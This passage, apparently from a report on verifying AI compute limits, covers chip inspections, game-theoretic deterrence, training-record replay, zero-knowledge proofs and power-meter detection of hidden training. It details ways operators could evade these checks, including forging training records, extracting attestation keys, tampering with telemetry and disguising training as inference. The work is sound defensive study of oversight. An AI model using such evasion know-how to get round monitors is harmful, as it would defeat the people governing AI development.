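| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 890 | 230 |
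| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 1,050 | 270 |
| World, sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 12,000 | 3,100 |
| World, projected for end of 2026 | 53 million | 32,000 | 8,100 |

The accuracy of these results depends on the estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 equivalents, which corresponds to 750 to 1,300 inspections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that span a factor of about two for most of its figures. A real auditor would work from a list of actual chips instead of estimates.

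The worldwide rows matter because operators can collude. If ten companies each lent a tenth of the chips for a prohibited run, the run would look a tenth of its true size to an auditor who sampled only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all operators as a single one that owns the world's chips, which is practical only for the largest runs.

In 2023, Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. The estimate assumed a future worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector could handle 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, the inspections would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA has.

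That imagined stock equals 30 million H100s, which the world has probably passed during 2026. With the 53 million projected for the end of the year, the same method gives a little over 400 inspectors, which is still a small agency. If the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of inspectors will keep growing with the world's computing capacity. Raising the threshold along with the size of the largest runs would keep the number roughly stable, but better methods make a run of any given size more capable over time, so the runs that drop below the threshold may still be dangerous.

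Shavit's figure covers only chip inspections. It excludes searches for undeclared chips and the people and computers needed to compare snapshots with training records.

### Visits, logs and continuous monitors

The chip formula works with so few inspections because the evidence stays on the chip. Without logs, an inspector has to arrive while the violation is going on. If visits come at random times, on average v times a year, and a violation lasts D days, then

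detection probability = 1 − e^(−v × D / 365).

Even if inspectors recognise every violation they walk in on, short ones usually escape:

| Violation lasts | 1 visit a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 7 days | 2% | 21% | 63% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 3% | 13% |

Monthly surprise visits would work well for detecting a three-month training run, provided the inspectors could tell what the chips were computing, but poorly for detecting someone who copies a model's weights in an afternoon. To detect short events, the auditor needs a monitoring device that is always on, or a record that the operator can't erase before the next visit.

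Taking more snapshots can slow a training run, because when one chip pauses to save a snapshot, the others may have to wait. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the 49,000-chip version of Shavit's example would produce about 4,900 snapshots a day, or one every 18 seconds. If each one held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose nearly 6% of its time. Shavit recognises that such pauses could become expensive and wants snapshots to be as rare as detection allows.

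An auditor who wants quicker results needs either more frequent snapshots or more inspections. With a monitoring period of a week instead of 30 days, a chip in the run has only a 50% chance of having saved a snapshot, and the formula for the year-long run gives 113 inspections a year instead of 60. Saving snapshots more often would lower that number.

Continuous monitoring avoids the risk that a check comes too late, but it creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a monitor at a data centre checks the work every hour and wrongly flags permitted work once in every thousand checks. It would raise nearly nine false alarms a year. If each of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers had one such monitor, investigators would have to deal with about 870 false alarms a year. To reduce this work, they could investigate only the most serious alarms and a random sample of the rest.

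### When the chance of being caught deters cheating

A 90% detection probability sounds high, but whether it deters an operator depends on the stakes. Suppose that cheating gains the operator b if nobody notices and costs it L if somebody does, and call the detection probability d. Cheating then brings (1 − d) × b − d × L on average. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

d > b / (b + L).

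To deter cheating, the auditor needs a detection probability above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, but only above 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. In the second case, Shavit's 60 inspections a year could fall to three. A low detection probability can deter cheating as well as a high one, provided the penalty is large and the operator believes it will be enforced.

False alarms weaken this effect. If the auditor also punishes honest operators with probability w, they face an expected loss of w × L, and the condition becomes d > (b + w × L) / (b + L). With a penalty equal to the gain and a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, the required detection probability rises from 50% to 55%.

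Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game, and Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed one for arms control in 1962. Because inspections cost money, the auditor would be tempted to stop inspecting if operators never cheated, and operators would then have a reason to cheat again. In equilibrium, neither side is predictable. Suppose that an inspection costs the auditor c and always prevents the harm, h, that an undetected violation would cause. The auditor is then indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when operators cheat a fraction c / h of the time.

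In this simple game, a larger penalty lets the auditor inspect less often but does not reduce cheating. The auditor can do better by committing in advance to an inspection rate slightly above b / (b + L), as Michael Maschler showed in 1966 for a similar game. A regulator should therefore publish how often it will inspect, keep the dates and the chosen chips secret, and have a budget that nobody can cut if inspections find no cheating for a few years.

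When penalties are small relative to the gains from cheating, deterrence requires near-certain detection. If the largest fine is a hundredth of what a developer expects to earn from a prohibited model, the detection probability has to exceed 99%. For a government ready to leave an agreement, the loss from being caught may be close to zero, so the required probability approaches 100%.

Deterrence can also fail even when penalties are large, if the operator keeps the gain after being caught. The operator then always receives the gain b and loses the penalty L only when caught, so deterrence requires a detection probability d > b / L. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection is not enough. This could realistically happen with AI because a prohibited model remains useful after it is discovered. The first condition would apply only if a regulator could seize the model and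 every copy, including any on consumer hardware, which Shavit expects to be able to run it.

For this reason, the probability that matters is often that of detection before the run ends. Shavit's worked example allows the auditor up to 30 days after the end, which may be too late. If inspections are equally effective throughout a run and have a 90% chance of catching it by the end, they have only a 68% chance of catching it by the halfway point.

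Shavit's solution is to look for a smaller run. To find the run in the example after a quarter of its computation, an auditor can replace H with H / 4 in the formula, which raises the number of inspections from 60 to 240 a year. But a quarter of a prohibited run may look just like a complete, permitted one unless the auditor has a filed plan to compare it with.

### Evidence from workplaces and pollution control

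These formulas assume that operators weigh the risks and benefits of breaking the rules and that auditors report what they find. Economists have tested how real companies, auditors and officials behave, mostly in workplace safety and pollution control.

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some companies in hazardous industries to inspect, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the companies' survival.

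Random selection makes this strong evidence that inspections work, because the regulator did not pick companies that were about to improve anyway. The uninspected companies faced the same risk of a visit, so the study measured what an actual inspection adds to the threat of one, not whether surprise works. Most of the companies were probably not hiding anything, and fixed problems after an inspector pointed out hazards or a fine got the managers' attention. AI developers with poor logs or weak internal controls might respond in the same way, but a developer that is hiding a training run already knows about its violation. The study found no visible harm to business, which is encouraging, but AI inspections might be more disruptive if they involve removing servers or asking about trade secrets, which safety inspections do not.

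The same researchers later studied a national programme. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a trial of inspections at the most hazardous American workplaces outside construction, where injury rates were two to four times the national average. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. It also calculated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

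A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the same conclusion. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, because officials already had a good idea which factories were the worst polluters.

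An AI auditor doesn't yet know which sites are most likely to break the rules, because there is no history of training violations to learn from. Developers can also move a computation to another building much more easily than a factory owner can move a chimney, so a site's past violations may not predict its future ones. Random selection is the safer choice at first, and the auditor could shift some inspections, though not all, towards suspicious sites as evidence builds up.

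The Gujarat regulator also took part in an earlier experiment about who pays the auditor. Factories there had to commission regular pollution audits from private firms that the factories chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 factories over two years. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

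Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the results can't show how much each one contributed.

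This is probably the most useful of the studies for AI, since the auditors' incentive to misreport had little to do with pollution technology. An audit firm that depends on an AI developer for its next contract has the same reason to report a number just under the threshold. A regulator could collect a fee from all developers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a random sample of their checks. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms could audit a frontier training run and some of them may already work for the developers. The repeat checks would still be possible, and the regulator could also use them to learn how often auditors make honest mistakes.

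Predictable monitoring can also tempt people to behave well only when they are being watched. Many American air pollution monitors used to take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used satellite measurements to show that particle pollution in monitored areas was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on days when the monitors were on, which suggests that local governments helped to keep pollution down on those days.

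A gap of 1.6% is small, but much air pollution comes from traffic, homes and factories that can't easily stop for a day. An AI operator could easily pause a training run at a checkpoint before a scheduled visit, load some permitted work and resume the next day. Pausing one day in six would lengthen the run by only a fifth, so AI operators would probably exploit a published schedule far more than American cities did. For chip logs, Shavit likewise requires snapshots at random times, because an operator that knew when one was due could put false weights in the chip's memory just beforehand.

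China dealt with unreliable pollution figures by taking measurement away from local officials. Local governments had reported their own air quality, and their superiors judged them partly by the results. The central government then installed automatic monitors, starting on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the switches. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air itself would not have changed that much on the days the monitors started, so most of the rise must have come from the reporting, though some of it may reflect better instruments rather than the end of false figures. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that people had been buying too little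 protection.

The Chinese study supports automatic readings that go directly to the auditor, such as those from power meters or chip logs. But operators could tamper with the instruments instead of falsifying reports. Chinese press reports said environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into automatic air monitors in 2016 to lower their readings. A data centre operator has more skill and privacy than those officials, and it may control the chip that does the measuring. An air monitor also measures the pollution itself, whereas a power meter measures only electricity, which permitted and prohibited runs both use.

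## Chip logs and the replay of training records

The snapshots in Shavit's scheme are useful only if the auditor can trace them to a genuine training record and trust the chips that saved them.

### From a snapshot to a training record

The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, logs the weights at random moments. It pauses the chip, copies the slice of weights in memory to the operator's storage and computes a hash of the slice. The operator must not be able to alter the hash, so the firmware either stores it in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to or sends it to a central server that the auditor trusts. If the hash goes to a server, the chip stays paused until it receives a confirmation, so the operator cannot block the message and keep the chip running.

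An inspector who finds a hash in the log asks the operator for the matching weights. The operator can't substitute others, because they would give a different hash. A slice of the weights contains at least millions of values, and training with different data or settings would almost never produce the same ones. The developer must therefore hand over a training record that leads to those weights. The auditor checks that the record is genuine, then checks whether the run broke any rule.

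Small runs need records too, because an auditor can't tell from a slice of weights how long the model had been training. These records take a lot of storage, since a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the program alongside the snapshot, or letting chips run only programs that the auditor's server has approved.

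Some data-centre chips do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training, and would exempt some chips from logging until somebody finds a way. The guarantee would then cover only the remaining chips.

### Whether the auditor can trust the chip

A cheating operator would want to replace the logging firmware with a version that logs nothing. Secure boot makes this harder. When the chip starts, a small built-in program checks the firmware for the manufacturer's digital signature and won't run it without one. For this to work, the manufacturer must sign only firmware that keeps logs, and the chip must reject older signed versions that don't. Nvidia used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, then accidentally released a driver in 2021 that removed the limit. Secure boot therefore depends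 on the reliability of the company that signs the firmware, and a government might be able to make that company cooperate.

Attestation lets a chip show a remote auditor what it is running. The chip signs a hash of its firmware with a secret key, and the auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. Baker and colleagues describe an extension called a workload certificate, in which the chip signs a statement that particular code and data produced a particular model. If auditors could fully trust these certificates, they wouldn't need to replay any of the training.

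Anyone who steals the key can sign false statements on any computer. Hardware experts generally assume that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat secure boot and attestation. Shavit therefore relies on tamper-evident packaging, which shows damage if somebody opens it, and on inspectors who examine a random sample of chips.

But some attacks leave the chip intact. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's main processor and its memory and read the data passing through. According to SecurityWeek, they could extract the attestation keys of Intel and AMD processors and use them to compromise Confidential Computing, the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker could then run AI work outside the protected mode while the attestation still looked valid. Intel (2025) repeated that its protection does not cover physical attacks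 of this kind.

A cloud customer can often accept that limit because the cloud company guards the building, but in an audit the operator under suspicion controls the building. A seal on the AI chip alone would not reveal the device, and the operator could remove the device once it had copied the keys. Inspectors would have to seal the whole server before the operator received it.

Baker and colleagues doubt that chipmakers will fix these weaknesses soon. Stronger security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Existing protections may be enough to enforce domestic rules, because a company that attacked its own chips would take a serious legal risk for little gain. They are inadequate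 against a government with its own hardware laboratories.

### Replaying part of a run

Even with an honest log, the auditor still has to check the training record. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the auditor repeats only parts of it. The best-known method is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. A thief might have the finished weights but not the history behind them. The developer saves a checkpoint every k updates, and the auditor then

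1. checks that the starting weights look random;
2. picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints;
3. loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and trains for k updates on the recorded data;
4. accepts the record if the results differ from the later checkpoints by less than a small tolerance.

By 2022, other researchers had found ways to forge records that passed. A forger needs only a chain of checkpoints and data in which each replayed segment ends close enough to the next checkpoint. The tolerance makes it possible to construct such a chain without reproducing a real training run.

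An auditor has a harder task than someone settling an ownership dispute. Shavit points out that a developer hiding a prohibited run has the true record to work from, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. He judges a checking method by how long the auditor needs to run it and how long a forger needs to beat it. When he wrote in 2023, no known method was provably both fast to run and slow to beat.

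A developer might falsely claim that a snapshot shows random weights from before any training, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To block these easy forgeries, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the auditor can regenerate them. Further training of an existing model would need an exception, presumably with a link to the earlier record.

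The developer could also log a hash of its data and settings before training begins. The developer doesn't yet know which weights the chips will save, so it can't design a false record to match them. This method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance.

Auditors can also keep some of their tests secret, and developers have to submit the training record before they learn which tests auditors will run on it. Since replay exposes the developer's data and weights, it would take place on isolated machines that both sides trust.

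### Why honest replays differ

Proof-of-learning needs a tolerance because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and its software. The differences are tiny, but each update starts from the result of the last one, so the differences between two honest runs gradually grow.

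One solution is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that this lengthens training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown is greater when developers split individual layers across several chips, as they often do with large models. The available settings that fix the order of exchanges between chips make those exchanges 64% to 89% slower, and the paper proposes writing special software to avoid this.

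The alternative is to set a better tolerance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients (the corrections that training calculates for each weight) instead of the weights. They run the same honest training on different chips to learn how much the gradients normally vary. They then set a limit for each percentile of the differences, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

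The researchers tested this on ten GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI training) with language and image models. They tried dropping part of the data, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision, altering the data, and using an attack designed by someone who knew the limits. None of these succeeded, although the designed attack did get past proof-of-learning, even when the auditor kept a checkpoint for every update.

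The method wrongly rejected an average of 0.055% of honest work, and at most 1.1%, when the auditor reused the limits on different data, settings or chips. An auditor would need 305 checks for 99% detection at Microsoft's Fairwater site (section 3). If those rates apply to each check, the auditor would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate, and would expect about three at the highest rate. An auditor could investigate that many by replaying the same segments on the developer's type of chip.

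OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation. In one test, the developer kept evidence only at every 2,000th update, which reduced storage almost 2,000-fold. But Su and colleagues designed OVIG for customers who hire a company to train a model further, so the customer writes the training plan and the auditors may see the data. A frontier developer writes its own plan and wants to keep its data secret. OVIG also doesn't cover direct manipulation of the optimiser state.

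### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid most of the rounding problem by replaying updates on the same chips, moments after they happen. They published the system in September to help researchers verify one another's results, but an auditor could use it too. A checking program runs beside the training software, and at each update it

1. records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state and a hash of the data;
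2. records the new fingerprint and hash once the update is complete;
3. uses a hash of the record so far to make a random choice about whether to check the update;
4. if it does, repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results;
5. signs the record, together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

The choice of which updates to check comes after the developer has committed to a result, so the developer can't cheat only on updates that will escape the check. Linking each record to the one before it prevents anyone from removing or inserting an update later. The auditor can read the finished chain in a single pass on an ordinary processor, but also needs the starting weights and the final model. If the weights are secret, this step would have to happen on a machine that both the auditor and the developer trust.

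The fingerprint has to be quick enough to compute at every update. The program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table of random numbers and hashes the result. If the narrow table has l columns, a forger who wants to change a row of weights without affecting the fingerprint has to change at least l + 1 weights in that row, not just one or two.

The data record also contains hashes of every short passage, so an auditor can check whether a particular text was in the training data. This would help enforce a ban on certain training data, such as some biological sequences. But the hashes match only exact text, so a developer could avoid a match by reformatting the data.

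In the tests, the program replayed 1% of updates. At that rate, a single false update would usually escape detection, but the chance that k false updates all escape is roughly 0.99^k. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore 95% for 300 false updates and 99% for about 460. In a run as long as the K2 Team's 450,000-update pre-training, 460 updates would be only 0.1% of the total.

Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training data in experiments, and the detection rates closely matched their calculations. Detection was nearly certain for the amounts of altered data that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They also tried to change the answers of a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint check caught every attempt they reported.

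These experiments matter because the mathematical guarantee is weaker for small changes to the weights. When the program replays an update, it compares the fingerprint, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. A change to a few thousand of two billion weights would almost certainly pass if it left the fingerprint and optimiser state intact. In the tests, changes that the fingerprint missed had almost no effect on the model's output, but a patient attacker might find some with a larger effect.

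The researchers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, with 2.02 billion, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and 19% is close to the higher figure. It would add about $19 million to a $100 million training run. The largest test used two chips and a model with about half a per cent as many weights as the K2 Team's biggest, so nobody yet knows the overhead on thousands of chips.

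The system requires the auditor to trust the checking program instead of the training software. This program runs on the developer's own machine, yet has to keep its signing keys secret from the developer. The tested version hides them in deliberately scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't extract, alter or imitate this code, but they don't claim that it is completely secure. They had no professional security audit. Instead, they asked an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model to forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but a government could attempt a much stronger attack.

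A stronger version would run the checking program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that the program ran correctly. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume something like this, but they measured speed on the version with scrambled code, so the 1.19 figure doesn't include any slowdown from the virtual machine.

Restarts could also complicate an audit. Under the guarantee, an abandoned run counts as a failure, because otherwise a developer could discard any attempt in which the random check caught it cheating. The K2 Team restarted from earlier checkpoints many times for ordinary reasons, so an auditor of a frontier run would need a rule for recording every restart.

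### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that show a developer trained a model correctly on a particular dataset and reveal nothing else about the model or the data. In the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a valid proof rules out swapped training examples, skipped or reordered updates and altered settings, except with negligible probability. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's chips or see its data.

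The training method usually stays visible because it is part of what the auditor checks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the method is often a trade secret. Cost is the bigger problem. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs about a model's answers, proofs of each training step, and proofs of some property of the training or the resulting model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a property of the finished model, which takes far less computation than proving the training steps. The table compares their system with earlier ones, using figures from their paper and, for VeriLoRA, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

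| System | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One update of an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit | One update of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with a declared privacy protection | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| VeriLoRA | One update of a small add-on to a language model | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
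| zkLLMPoT | A finished language model's score on a short text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 450,000 updates would take 12.6 years for a model with only 10 million weights. Many machines could work on the proofs at once, but the total computation would stay the same.

With zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The developer then commits to its weights by publishing a short value that binds it to them, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the models in the table. The auditor chooses the test text only after this commitment, so the developer can't adapt the model to it. The developer returns a score and a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Generating the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

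The proof shows that a particular model gets a particular score on the auditor's text. It doesn't show what data the developer used, how many updates it made or how much compute it used, so a model trained with ten times the permitted compute could have an equally valid proof. Although its full title includes the word "training", zkLLMPoT is a way to evaluate a secret model. It could help an auditor check a rule about capabilities but not a compute threshold.

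The timings also need some caution. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, instead of timing complete proofs for real models. The test text was 512 tokens long, and the proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training itself without proving every calculation. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of its plan, data and starting weights before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Independent equipment records hashes of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that randomly selected results match the hashes. The proof can also include a running total of compute that must stay below a declared limit, as a compute threshold requires.

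They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about three years away. They list 13 unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving that gradients were calculated correctly. They say nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights. Kaizen handled a larger one, so they presumably mean a proof in the chips' own rounded arithmetic, which earlier systems replace with exact whole-number calculations. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, so it couldn't verify the K2 Team's largest model.

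Replay is the more practical choice for now. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also favours replay. Its tentative main plan is to repeat randomly chosen computations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an option if they mature.

### Runs that leave no record

A valid training record is evidence about only one run. A developer could produce a valid Training Witnesses certificate for a permitted model while training a prohibited one elsewhere. Shavit's snapshots can also cover runs the developer doesn't report, because they come from the chips. A snapshot that matches no training record would expose an undeclared run, but only if the chip has the logging firmware and is on the auditor's list.

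*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for checking compute between rival states, does not cover data centres that the auditor doesn't know about. Its author considers them a very important problem, but one with more political than technical solutions.

Within a known data centre, the auditor can look for signs that no large training run is under way. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally has a property the paper calls compartmentalisation, which frontier training can't have. It proposes ways to check for this property without revealing confidential information. When accounting for chip-hours, the auditor can take the figure for declared work from verified records, but the figure for what the chips actually did has to come from a measurement the developer doesn't control.

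## Power meters

A power meter can provide an independent measurement because the auditor can own it and clamp it to a cable without relying on the operator's chips or software. Four studies published between September and November 2026 tested how much an auditor could learn this way. Power readings turned out to be good evidence of the kind of work chips are doing but poor evidence of the amount.

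### Why training shows in electricity use

Calculating takes far more power than exchanging results, so when chips train in lockstep, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with every weight update. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues treat these swings as an engineering problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, because tens of thousands of chips produce them at the same time. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster can shed 80% to 95% of its load within a fraction of a second, and does so every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports cycles of about a second, with calculation taking up 55% to 80% of each.

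Inference lacks this regular pattern. Chips serving requests also work in steps, producing one token after another, but the steps keep changing as requests arrive and finish. Servers are not synchronized with one another either, so much of their variation cancels out. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise finds that inference does not create similar patterns at the scale of a whole facility.

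The rhythm is visible outside the laboratory. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility. The records contained a swing that repeated about every 2.5 seconds, which looked like a grid fault at first but came from the work in the data centres.

A chip that trains a model alone has no other chips to wait for, so the regular swings in its power draw are much smaller. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports swings of only about 0.4% on a single Nvidia A100. Monitors on individual chips therefore look for the brief drop in power when the chip updates the weights at the end of a training step. During this update, which inference doesn't have, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

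### Telling training from other work on one chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The coil senses the magnetic field of a changing current, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other states, from sorting numbers to sitting idle.

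They then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to sort the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. They used four kinds of disguise, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They trained the software on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest one. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms in the recordings they already had, so it would probably cause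 some in new ones.

An auditor could also read the sensors built into the chips, which requires no new equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Testing nine models provides broader evidence than testing one H200. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Against the hardest disguises, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

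The operator's own software delivers the readings, so the operator could tamper with them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this, but no such hardware is in use yet. A cloud company can already use the method to learn what its customers are running, because the customers don't control the machines. An auditor who distrusts the operator needs an outside sensor, access to the server to install it, and a way to protect it afterwards.

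### Checking work against a declaration

Software that learns from examples of prohibited work may miss such work when it is disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the auditor record only the work that the operator has declared, and the monitor flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor cuts the recording into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each window's rhythm and frequencies. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random. A window unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work. An alarm starts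 when three of five successive windows score above it. A new window begins every second, so an alarm can start quickly.

On the test day, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor found all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, though the study counts as found 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already sounding. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In tests of five kinds of concealment, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. But none of the five adapted to the monitor, and the hardest case scored only slightly above the threshold.

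An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. While the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The operator therefore has to declare everything the chip does, and somebody has to record all of it.

These reference recordings are the weak point. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually reveals the mistake by raising false alarms. When idling was left out, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted reference is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor works. Honest errors can have the same effect. One reference contained only permitted work but was badly put together, and the monitor using it missed all 188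 episodes.

Kimpson suggests that inspectors witness the recordings and make them over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson also suggests that they occasionally run known training to check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the blind one flagged 0.17%. The test has to resemble permitted work closely, because a monitor with subtler damage could still flag obvious training. Inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a reference warhead face a similar difficulty, since they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

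Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published software on the new recordings. One version labelled every window of prompt reading as training. Another mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but missed the hardest hidden run completely. The equipment and settings differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it suggests that 97% accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another, even with the same model of chip.

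### Metering a whole data centre

At a site with 100,000 chips, one meter on the main power supply would be much easier to install and guard than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether one meter would be enough to detect a large training run. Measurements from whole data centres are mostly trade secrets, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated them. In their model, one large training run takes 90% of the power available for AI work, alongside eight small training jobs. In the permitted alternative, inference replaces the large run.

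Their detector works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, it measures the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for the strongest rhythm that continues from piece to piece, with a penalty for sudden jumps.
4. It raises an alarm if that rhythm is stronger than a threshold, which only 1% of simulated permitted windows exceed.

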